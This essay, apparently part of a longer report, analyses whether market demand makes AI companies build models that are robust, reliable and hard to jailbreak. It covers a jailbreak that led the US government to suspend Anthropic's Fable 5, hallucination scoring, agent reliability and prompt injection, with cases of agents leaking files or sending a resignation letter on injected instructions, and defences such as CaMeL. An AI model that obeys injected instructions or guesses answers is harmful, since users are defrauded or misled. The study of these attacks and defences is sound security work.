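Severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, and OpenAI says its safeguards for GPT-5.6 are meant to prevent it even if an attacker completes one of them. By that standard, a jailbreak that produces a single forbidden answer is tolerable, but one that keeps working throughout a long hacking task is much more serious. The jailbreaks that AISI reportedly found before launch were of the more serious kind.

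Anthropic and OpenAI set these targets for themselves, and each can revise its own. In June 2026 the US government imposed a stricter demand on one of the two companies, with a few hours' notice.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive security work. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the launch several times and that nobody had objected.

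On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

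The two sides give different accounts of Friday's events. An official said the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The company's source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and didn't explain the threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5* relays Sacks's account and cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor's sources were anonymous, and it was unclear what evidence the officials had.

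At about 5.30 p.m. the White House sent Anthropic a letter placing both models under export controls. The order barred every foreign national from using them, including those living in the United States, citizens of allied countries and many of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. Users lost access by about 10 p.m., three days after the launch.

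Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reports that three less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic called the behaviour routine defensive work that Fable 5's wide safety margin would normally have blocked as a precaution. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

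The comparison with weaker models is a good answer to the examples in the report. It doesn't show how much more someone might have obtained from Fable 5 by pushing the technique further, and officials who had learned of the problem the night before could not have known.

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations it trusted resume using Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, had examined both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

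Anthropic also made commitments that went beyond the repair:

- Before it releases a model that advances capabilities relevant to national security, designated officials will be able to test both the model and its safeguards.
- It will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and share new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will set up teams and set aside computing power for joint research.
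- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

It also promised to monitor the main channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock, and began work on a severity scale that the Frontier Model Forum's draft later resembled.

### Two readings of the order

On one reading, the government demanded more than the market did. Customers wanted Fable 5, and many of those who complained thought it refused too much. No ordinary buyer would have given it up because a researcher had got it to find some bugs. The weakness had cost Anthropic almost nothing in sales until the order, which cost it 18 days of sales. The company then accepted outside testing of its safeguards. If governments can do this, premise 3 is too pessimistic about at least one of its five pressures.

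Officials also objected to how Anthropic responded to the jailbreak, however severe it was. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic showed a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order if it had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Suspending a model while a problem is investigated can be sensible even if the problem turns out to be minor. The promises of faster reporting and constant monitoring directly address the complaint about Anthropic's response.

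On the other reading, the government acted without an agreed standard for how severe a jailbreak must be to require action. Anthropic points out that neither companies nor governments had one. According to F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales*, the company had argued publicly that a narrow jailbreak, of a kind that every deployed model has, should not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. If such a jailbreak did justify a recall, AISI's record suggests that the government could recall every model on the market.

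The repair fits this second reading better, because the government's intervention produced a classifier aimed at one reported technique. Blocking that technique 99% of the time is little evidence that the classifier would block the next one. A firm that fears such orders has a strong reason to fix whatever officials have heard about, which may not be its worst weakness. It also has less reason to welcome outside researchers, since one report can lead the government to order its product off the market.

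Most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, but CAISI's reported judgement and the quick return with a narrow fix both suggest that the company was largely right about the severity. That doesn't make the first reading wrong, since the government did get more than customers had asked for. But it never specified how much resistance would be enough, so neither Anthropic nor its rivals could tell from the order what level to aim for.

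AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the government soon decided to restrict access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as well. One person told Axios the arrangement was "a de-facto licensing regime", and an official said that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. Because that threshold depends on what a model can do, a company whose model falls just below it could still sell that model even if an attacker can break it for $58.

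## Hallucination and reliability when nobody is attacking

Invented facts and wrongly deleted files, unlike jailbreaks, mostly hurt the AI company's own customers, so the commercial incentive to prevent them should be strongest. Customers do seem to care. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI.

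### Why training produces false answers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucinations to the two main stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and they show that this leads to some errors even if every sentence in the text is true.

Their proof compares writing true sentences with the easier job of sorting sentences into true and false. Any language model can do the sorting, because it assigns a probability to each sentence, and one can label everything above a cut-off as true. If the model sorts a mixture that is half true and half false, the share of false sentences it writes will be at least twice the share it sorts wrongly, apart from some usually small corrections.

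A model can learn to tell good spelling from bad because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that never appeared in its training text. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once is a reasonable estimate of the share that never appear. If 20% appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has only been pretrained to invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives.

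Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already proved a version of this for arbitrary facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Their result concerns models that have only learned to predict text, so despite the title, it doesn't show that hallucination is unavoidable in every model. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the newer paper, OpenAI points out that a finished model can avoid false answers by declining to answer.

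### Why models guess anyway

Training after pretraining could teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think it often fails to because developers compare models using tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its rubric might still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer containing made-up details.

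They propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, answering is worth on average

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if c is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would lose a point on average by answering, while one with a 95% chance would gain half a point.

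The rule also describes what different buyers need. Someone settling an argument in a pub loses about as much from a wrong answer as she gains from a right one, so a threshold of 50% suits her. If a false citation harms a lawyer 99 times as much as a correct one helps him, he should want only answers that are at least 99% likely to be right. A company that sells the same model to both has to choose a default threshold.

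OpenAI's results for two small models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, show how much the scoring matters. The last three rows apply different penalties to the published percentages.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| With a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |
| With a penalty of 9 | −651 | −212 |

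The older o4-mini scores two points higher on an ordinary leaderboard, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. With the nine-point penalty, either model would have scored higher by answering nothing. That comparison is a little unfair, since both models might have declined more often if their instructions had mentioned a penalty.

The paper, three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI, attributes much of the problem to benchmarks that the whole field shares. But companies don't have to train their models to guess. OpenAI's newer model gave about two-thirds fewer wrong answers and lost only two points of accuracy. The benchmarks probably matter mainly because they make a cautious model look worse to buyers who see only the leaderboard, which gives each company a reason to wait for its rivals to release cautious models first.

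### Knowledge and caution in late 2026

Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual recall that deducts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5. In the autumn 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with a net score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly (68%) but came third with a net score of 46.

The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable 5.1 must have got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a "hallucination rate" of 11%, which here means that it gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it didn't get right. Together with its net score, this implies that it got about 59% right and fewer than 5% wrong, and gave a partial answer or none to the rest.

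Without a penalty, Fable 5.1 scores about nine points higher than Gemini 4 Carbon. With a nine-point penalty, Gemini would score about 18 and Fable about −130. A student brainstorming for an essay could sensibly prefer Fable, while someone who can't check the answers should prefer Gemini. Either user could let the model search the web, which reduces hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues note that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess if the search finds nothing.

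Firms are still improving their models. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model on the benchmark's previous set of questions, at 57%, but had a net score of only 20, which means it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly. By September, GPT-6 Astra led the benchmark with a net score of 44.

A low hallucination rate isn't enough to show that a model is reliable, because a model that never answers would have a rate of zero. The lowest rate in September was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. That result still fits OpenAI's argument that recognising the limits of its knowledge takes a model much less computation than answering accurately.

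### A hundred steps in a row

An agent that books a trip or repairs a program has to get many steps right. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the job, the agent completes a 100-step job about 37% of the time (0.99^100).

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

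An agent doing a job ten times as long needs roughly a tenth of the error rate per step to have the same chance of success. This is a problem for premise 2, because customers will want better reliability as they give agents longer jobs.

Real agents can do better than the table suggests if they correct their own mistakes. An agent that corrected nine out of ten mistakes would raise its effective success rate per step from 99% to 99.9%. But an early mistake can make later ones more likely. Rabanser and colleagues describe how an agent that misreads a question may start the wrong web search and compound the misunderstanding at every later step.

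Failures also tend to recur on the same tasks. *build for reliability*, a newsletter post, describes early results on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. The best agents completed fewer than half of the retail tasks on a single attempt, and fewer than 25% when they had to succeed on all eight attempts. If each task had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, agents would have completed only 0.4% of them eight times in a row. A figure near 25% therefore means that some tasks were consistently easy and others consistently hard, so a buyer can learn which tasks to keep away from the agent.

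### The same task five times

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. (Other researchers had found errors in τ-bench's remaining 24 airline tasks.) Each agent tried each task five times. The researchers also reworded instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were.

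They conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, with moderate improvement on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The τ-bench results for three models come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
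| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Confidence ranks a success above a failure | 41% | 57% | 72% |
| Tasks with a rule violation | 64% | 5% | 6% |

Outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. Claude 3 Haiku could therefore score 0.761 while failing about four-fifths of the time. Rabanser and colleagues chose this measure to separate reliability from ability.

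Buyers care more about how many tasks the agent gets right every time, and that number has risen much faster than the consistency score. The published averages imply that Claude 3 Haiku succeeded on all five attempts at no more than about three of the 26 tasks, while GPT-5.5 did so on at least 15. The consistency score hardly moved because failing a task every time counts as much as succeeding every time. The claim that reliability lags capability is true of the score, but it understates what customers have gained.

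The tasks in between are still a problem. GPT-5.5's score implies that it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on about five to seven of the 26 tasks. An accurate warning would let a person take over in those cases. The agent's stated confidence is only moderately useful as a warning, because it scores 72% (third row of the table) and a coin toss would score 50%.

On GAIA, this ability to tell successes from failures has not noticeably improved, and it has worsened in some of the newest models, even though their average confidence has become more accurate. If an agent reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them, its average confidence is exactly right, but users can't tell from it which tasks to check.

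The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues used one agent design per benchmark and relied on an older model, GPT-4o, to judge rule violations. It also predates GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI claims far fewer unintended outcomes. Independent tests of deployed products would be better evidence, but Strauss and colleagues point out that only the companies have the logs of how customers use their models and what goes wrong. Philanthropies, including Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving, helped fund the Princeton study, and OpenAI and Google contributed computing credits.

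### Why customers accept less

A customer sees "I don't know" immediately, but she may never find out that a confident answer was false. Suppose a false answer does her nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, so that she should want a model to answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. If she notices only one false answer in ten, a false answer will seem to do only 0.9 times as much harm as a right one does good. She will then be happy with a model that answers whenever it is at least 47% likely to be right, and a more cautious model will seem less capable to her.

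Professional buyers are more likely to find mistakes and have more to lose from them. For example, courts have fined lawyers for citing invented cases. Artificial Analysis worked with the legal AI company Harvey on a benchmark of 120 legal tasks. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This is good evidence that legal buyers want something stricter than a chatbot leaderboard, though it doesn't show how much more they would pay for it.

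The buyer of a system is also not always the one it harms. New York City chose a chatbot that gave businesses advice to break the law, and the businesses would have borne the consequences of following it. Patients are in a similar position when a hospital buys a system, unless the law makes the hospital pay for their injuries.

### When checking is cheaper

Many customers don't need a more reliable agent because they check its work. Rabanser and colleagues say human review has allowed coding assistants to spread widely despite their mistakes. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan call this a reliability "discount" in *New Paper*, a newsletter article about the study.

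To see how large the discount can be, suppose a job takes an employee an hour. Checking an agent's version takes her ten minutes, and if she finds a mistake, she does the job herself. A mistake she misses takes 1,000 hours to fix.

| Agent's accuracy | Average cost with checking | Average cost without checking |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16 minutes | 100 hours |
| 99% | 10.6 minutes | 10 hours |
| 99.9% | 10.1 minutes | 1 hour |
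| 99.99% | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |

Raising reliability from 90% to 99% saves this customer more than five minutes a job, but raising it from 99% to 99.9% saves only about half a minute more. The next large gain comes when she can stop checking, which makes sense only above about 99.98%. Rabanser and colleagues expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. If they are right, a developer would have to fund a lot of difficult research before she would pay much for the results.

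The example assumes that she catches every mistake. If she misses one in ten, the missed mistakes add about an hour to each job when the agent is 99% accurate, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% would save most of that hour. Customers who overestimate how many mistakes they catch will therefore pay too little for reliability. Such overestimates are probably common, because long runs of correct work make people less careful.

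### Choice or difficulty

Easy checking doesn't fully explain why models remain unreliable, because part of the problem is technical. Rabanser and colleagues turned off deliberate randomness wherever the models allowed it, and results still varied between attempts. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

They think autonomous work in high-stakes settings needs accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that current agents are on track to reach it. They admit that extending their results in a straight line would give perfect reliability in three years, but they don't expect progress to be linear.

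Difficulty is a weaker excuse for false factual answers. Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.1 were on sale at the same time, and Fable 5.1 gave nearly five times as many wrong answers. Google evidently found a way to make a strong model decline to answer more often. Anthropic may have been unable to do the same without losing correct answers, or it may have judged that its customers preferred a model that tries to answer.

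The evidence is more mixed for agents. Their average confidence has become noticeably more accurate and they follow rules noticeably better, but their consistency has improved little. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistency is either harder to improve or not yet a focus of training, but they can't tell which because companies keep their training methods private.

Reliability improved more on τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, than on GAIA. Demand for reliability may explain some of the difference, since customer-service agents often act with nobody checking. But τ-bench is also more structured, which Rabanser and colleagues consider a possible explanation. A company could provide better evidence of demand by selling a slower, more consistent version of an agent at a higher price and publishing how many customers chose it.

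### Uses with too few buyers

A large group of demanding customers can pay for research that a small group cannot. Suppose cutting an agent's errors by another factor of ten costs $1 billion. A million lawyers could cover that by paying $1,000 each, but 200 operators of power grids and nuclear plants would have to pay $5 million each. Given what a failure would cost, they might be willing to, but first they would want proof that the improvement was real, and proving a very low failure rate takes an enormous amount of testing.

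By this reasoning, law and routine medical work probably have enough buyers to influence what the large AI companies build. Power grids, nuclear plants, air traffic control and the treatment of very rare diseases probably do not. A single failure in these fields can be disastrous, but their revenue is tiny compared with office work and coding.

Having few buyers is less dangerous where regulators keep unsuitable products out. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires flight-critical software to behave deterministically, so an agent that gives different results on identical attempts would fail the requirement. In fields without such a rule, an operator can buy the same agent that an accounting firm uses and connect it to much more dangerous equipment.

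## Prompt injection as a commercial reason to resist attackers

Prompt injection is the hardest case for Premise 2 because the victim is usually the paying customer, who has a selfish reason to want a product that withstands skilled attackers.

Suppose an email assistant can read a user's inbox, search her files and send messages for her. An attacker sends her an email containing instructions for the assistant. When she asks for a summary of her unread mail, the assistant reads the attacker's email with the rest and may follow the instructions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that forwards the user's tax documents to the attacker. This can happen without any mistake by the user, who may not find out for months.

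### One stream of text

David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against relying on the obvious comparison with SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by passing the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database doesn't run the text as a command. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text, and predicts what should come next. Training can make it much more likely to follow the user than the email, but nothing in the model enforces the difference.

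A misled assistant is especially dangerous when it has access to private data, reads content that strangers can write, and has the power to act. If the email assistant reads only messages from colleagues, an attacker first has to take over a colleague's account. If it can't send anything or open links, it has no direct way to pass on what it has read. An assistant with no private data has little to leak, although it could still make an unwanted purchase.

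Removing an assistant's power to act doesn't entirely remove the danger of prompt injection. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how their security firm, Blue41, tested the assistant of a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They found that a €0.02 transfer could make the assistant show the recipient a convincing, personalised phishing message when she asked about her recent transactions. People tend to trust what they read in their bank's app, so an attacker might persuade the customer to take actions that the assistant couldn't.

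### Two concessions in December 2025

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to online scams. It had launched Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, two months earlier. Two weeks before OpenAI's post, David C had said there was a good chance that nobody would ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers can fix SQL injection. He advised organisations that can't tolerate the remaining risk to consider not using a language model.

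OpenAI has a commercial interest in lowering expectations, but the NCSC does not, since it doesn't sell agents. But neither their predictions nor Vassilev's proof about guardrails establishes how much a successful attack costs.

The history of SQL injection shows how slowly a market can respond even when a good remedy exists. People first described the attack in the 1990s. By David C's account, it peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. He fears that companies will build AI into most of their applications and suffer a similar wave of breaches.

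### Training the model to resist

One kind of defence tries to make the model, or a filter around it, recognise and ignore injected instructions. OpenAI trains a second model to attack its browser agent. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns the reasoning and actions the agent would produce in response. The attacker uses this to revise the injection several times. In one successful attack, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, and it sent her chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trains the agent to resist the attacks that succeed.

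OpenAI can show its attacker the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. This should help OpenAI find weaknesses before they do, but it can't be sure it has found the ones that matter. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that the best attacks now resemble con artists' tricks, and that filters that screen incoming text usually miss them because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked on ChatGPT half the time in testing.

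Success rates have fallen a lot since then. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the company's safety tests, includes a benchmark that Gray Swan built with AI developers and the British and American government testing bodies. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they had worked on several models. A single attack succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. When an attacker was allowed 15 attempts, the rates rose to 2.0% and 20.0%. The most resistant model from a company other than Anthropic was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts.

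OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra, the newer model, and 27.0% of the time against Sol. These figures come from a larger set of 1,810 attacks. Sol did worse on it than on the smaller set, so Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5.

Even the lowest of these rates could leave many victims, because an attacker can send the same email to everybody. If a million people use assistants that each have a 0.2% chance of falling for a certain email, the attacker can expect about 2,000 victims. At Sol's 3.1%, he could expect 31,000. The lower rate is much better for customers, but the attacker still makes money. The company can notice and block a mass attack more easily than an attack on a single finance director, which may go undetected for much longer.

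### What the rates leave out

A company's models can do very well on tests that resemble their training. OpenAI builds its internal tests with GPT-Red, the automated attacker it also uses in training. On those tests, the success rate of indirect attacks, which are hidden in content the agent reads, fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an 18-fold improvement. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the improvement was only about threefold.

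The three versions of GPT-5.6 show the same problem more clearly. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's internal results from August, and Anthropic's card reports results on Gray Swan's benchmark.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded in OpenAI's tests | Attacker's success within 15 attempts in Gray Swan's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
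| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

A buyer who chose Luna because it looked safest in OpenAI's figures would have picked the version that Gray Swan's attackers broke most often.

The setting also affects the results. OpenAI built one test around a simulated message board containing improper instructions for agents, and repeatedly revised it to draw out bad behaviour. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

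Anthropic reports separate results for different uses of Opus 5. VentureBeat observed of an earlier system card that other companies don't do this. The figures below are for the model with extended reasoning turned on. An attacker got 200 attempts at each scenario in the first two rows and ten in the last.

| Use | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Attempts that succeeded with safeguards | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
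|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

In the coding test, the attacker broke 13 of the 40 scenarios, but would have broken about 27 if every attempt had had the same independent chance of success. In the computer-operation test, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario. Most situations therefore seem quite safe, but a few can be exploited repeatedly, which helps an attacker who can find out which ones they are.

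Anthropic argues that real attackers have a harder time because they don't know how their target has set up the agent, and they risk being detected with each attempt. This is a good argument for a company with an unusual set-up, but anyone can subscribe to a consumer email assistant and practise on their own inbox.

In other respects the tests may be too easy. The coding attacker had trained on earlier models, not on Opus 5. Anthropic has found that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at devising creative attacks, and its public bounty for breaking Opus 5 wasn't ready when it published the card. The zero for browsing is encouraging, but by the rule of three, 129 scenarios without a successful attack only show that fewer than about 2.3% of similar scenarios are vulnerable.

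The improvement is still impressive when Claude operates a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 an attacker with 200 attempts broke Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of these cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. Those percentages correspond to 11 and eight of 14 scenarios. The July test also had 14 scenarios, and the attacker broke Opus 5 in only one. The trend in coding is less clear, because Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in February but its successor Opus 4.8 later failed 7% of the time. Either the attacker had improved or the model had got worse.

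As with jailbreaks, more capable models weren't automatically more robust. In the browsing test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% against the less capable Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's strongest safeguards reduced both rates to zero.

### Limiting what a misled assistant can do

The other kind of defence assumes that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and restricts what happens next. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, is the best-known example. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after two and a half years of what he called "alarmingly little progress".

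CaMeL splits the assistant's work between two models and an ordinary program, as TechSpot explains. Suppose the user says, "Send Ana the report she asked for in her last email."

1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The plan is to fetch Ana's last email, find out which report she wants, and send it to her. This model never sees the email itself.
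2. An interpreter, which is conventional software and not a language model, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A *quarantined* model reads the email and extracts the name of the report. It has no tools and no memory, so an attacker who fools it can't make it do anything.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where every piece of data came from, and marks the report's name as coming from an untrusted email.
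5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks whether untrusted data affects the action in a way its rules forbid. If so, it blocks the action or asks the user.

An instruction in the email to forward all her tax documents now has no effect, because the plan contains no such step and the model that writes plans never reads the instruction. Willison had suggested using two models in a 2023 post, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. But if the plan takes the recipient's address from an email, an attacker can still supply his own address without changing the plan. The interpreter can catch this because it records where the address came from.

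An attacker might still get the quarantined model to name the wrong report, which the assistant would send unless a rule prevented it. The attacker could also put false statements into a summary, as in the Bunq test. But the plan's security depends on software whose behaviour engineers can inspect, so trying many wordings would not help an attacker change the plan.

The drawback is that the assistant completes fewer tasks. *AgentArmor* (2025), which proposes a different defence, points out that systems which plan first can't handle tasks where the user wants the agent to follow instructions it finds along the way. "Do what my manager asks in this email" is an ordinary request, but the privileged model can't plan for it without reading the email. *AutoDojo* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for these defences, notes that they all need a clear specification of what the agent is meant to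 do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write that their broader set of designs deliberately prevents agents from "solving arbitrary tasks", in a passage quoted by Willison (2025) in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*.

David C repeats a simpler rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An email assistant reading a stranger's message would then have only the powers its user would give the stranger, which are almost none. It could describe the message but couldn't put the stranger's proposed meeting in the user's calendar.

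### Which kind companies sell

In its March 2026 guidance, OpenAI accepts the principle behind these designs and compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it caps the refunds and flags suspicious requests. OpenAI recommends looking for a *source*, which is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, and a *sink*, which is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

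ChatGPT guards one important sink, data sent to third parties, with a mechanism called Safe Url. When the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, Safe Url either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer and prompts the assistant to find another way. This is much weaker than CaMeL, because the main model still reads untrusted content and selects the actions. But ordinary work seldom triggers Safe Url, so it rarely interrupts users.

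Microsoft has gone further, at least in research. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that it developed FIDES, which tracks the flow of information to prevent indirect injections deterministically. Anthropic's strongest setting, auto mode, combines a check on incoming content with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The classifier limits what a misled agent can do, but it could misclassify an action, whereas CaMeL's interpreter follows fixed rules.

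Users of the most general agents have to manage some risk themselves. Fortune (2025) reported that Atlas launched with a "logged out mode", which keeps the agent away from the user's accounts, and a "Watch Mode" for sensitive sites. OpenAI later advised users to check confirmation requests carefully and to avoid broad instructions, such as asking the agent to handle their email however it sees fit. This advice is sensible, but many people want an assistant precisely so that they can give such instructions.

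Confirmation requests work only if they appear when they are needed. In OpenAI's workplace tests, giving GPT-5.6 Sol a policy about when to seek approval cut its rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. For Astra, the rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and data leaks rose slightly, from 4.3% to 4.5%. These tests mostly concern ambiguous instructions, not hidden attacks, but they still show the limits of a policy that the model has to apply itself, since a model that doesn't recognise a leak won't ask about it. Safe Url doesn't depend on the assistant to recognise a leak. Both kinds of request also depend on users still reading them after approving dozens of others.

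A simple calculation shows why most buyers might accept this. Suppose an assistant saves an employer $5,000 a year per user, and a CaMeL-like version can do only four-fifths of the work. The employer gives up $1,000 a year per user by choosing the safer version. If a successful injection would do $50,000 of damage, the safer version is worth having only if it lowers the yearly chance of a successful attack by more than two percentage points. It can't do that if training has already brought the chance down to 1%. For a treasury department that could lose $50 million, a reduction of 0.002 percentage points would be enough.

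Better training therefore makes the stronger design harder to sell to ordinary offices. If a company halves the success rate of attacks on its product each year, most customers have a good reason to stay with the convenient product, though the treasury department still needs the stronger design. Premise 2 holds in a weaker form. Demand for robustness extends well beyond what users notice, because hardly anyone notices an injection, but it probably levels off before the adversarial-grade standard for all but the customers with the most to lose.

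### Losses and buyers' demands in 2026

How quickly demand levels off depends on what attacks cost, and public evidence on that is thin. The OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025) classed the risks OpenAI had discussed in Atlas as a hazard, not an incident, because nobody had reported any specific harm. Demonstrations have since become common. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counted four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July, one by attacking Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

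Buyers would learn much more from a documented theft, with a known loss and a confirmed injection, than from another demonstration. Such thefts may be happening even though none is on the public record. Companies seldom want to publicise them, and a victim whose documents leak may never connect the leak with an email her assistant summarised. But without loss figures, a buyer can't do the calculation above and is likely to give more weight to the work the assistant saves.

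Banks have been stricter. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) reports that large American banks found unapproved agents operating in customers' accounts, sometimes doing things the customers hadn't asked for. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America are restricting automated access, and many banks give certain AI tools read-only access. The banks are worried about more than prompt injection, but these restrictions are a design-level defence imposed by the banks rather than the AI companies.

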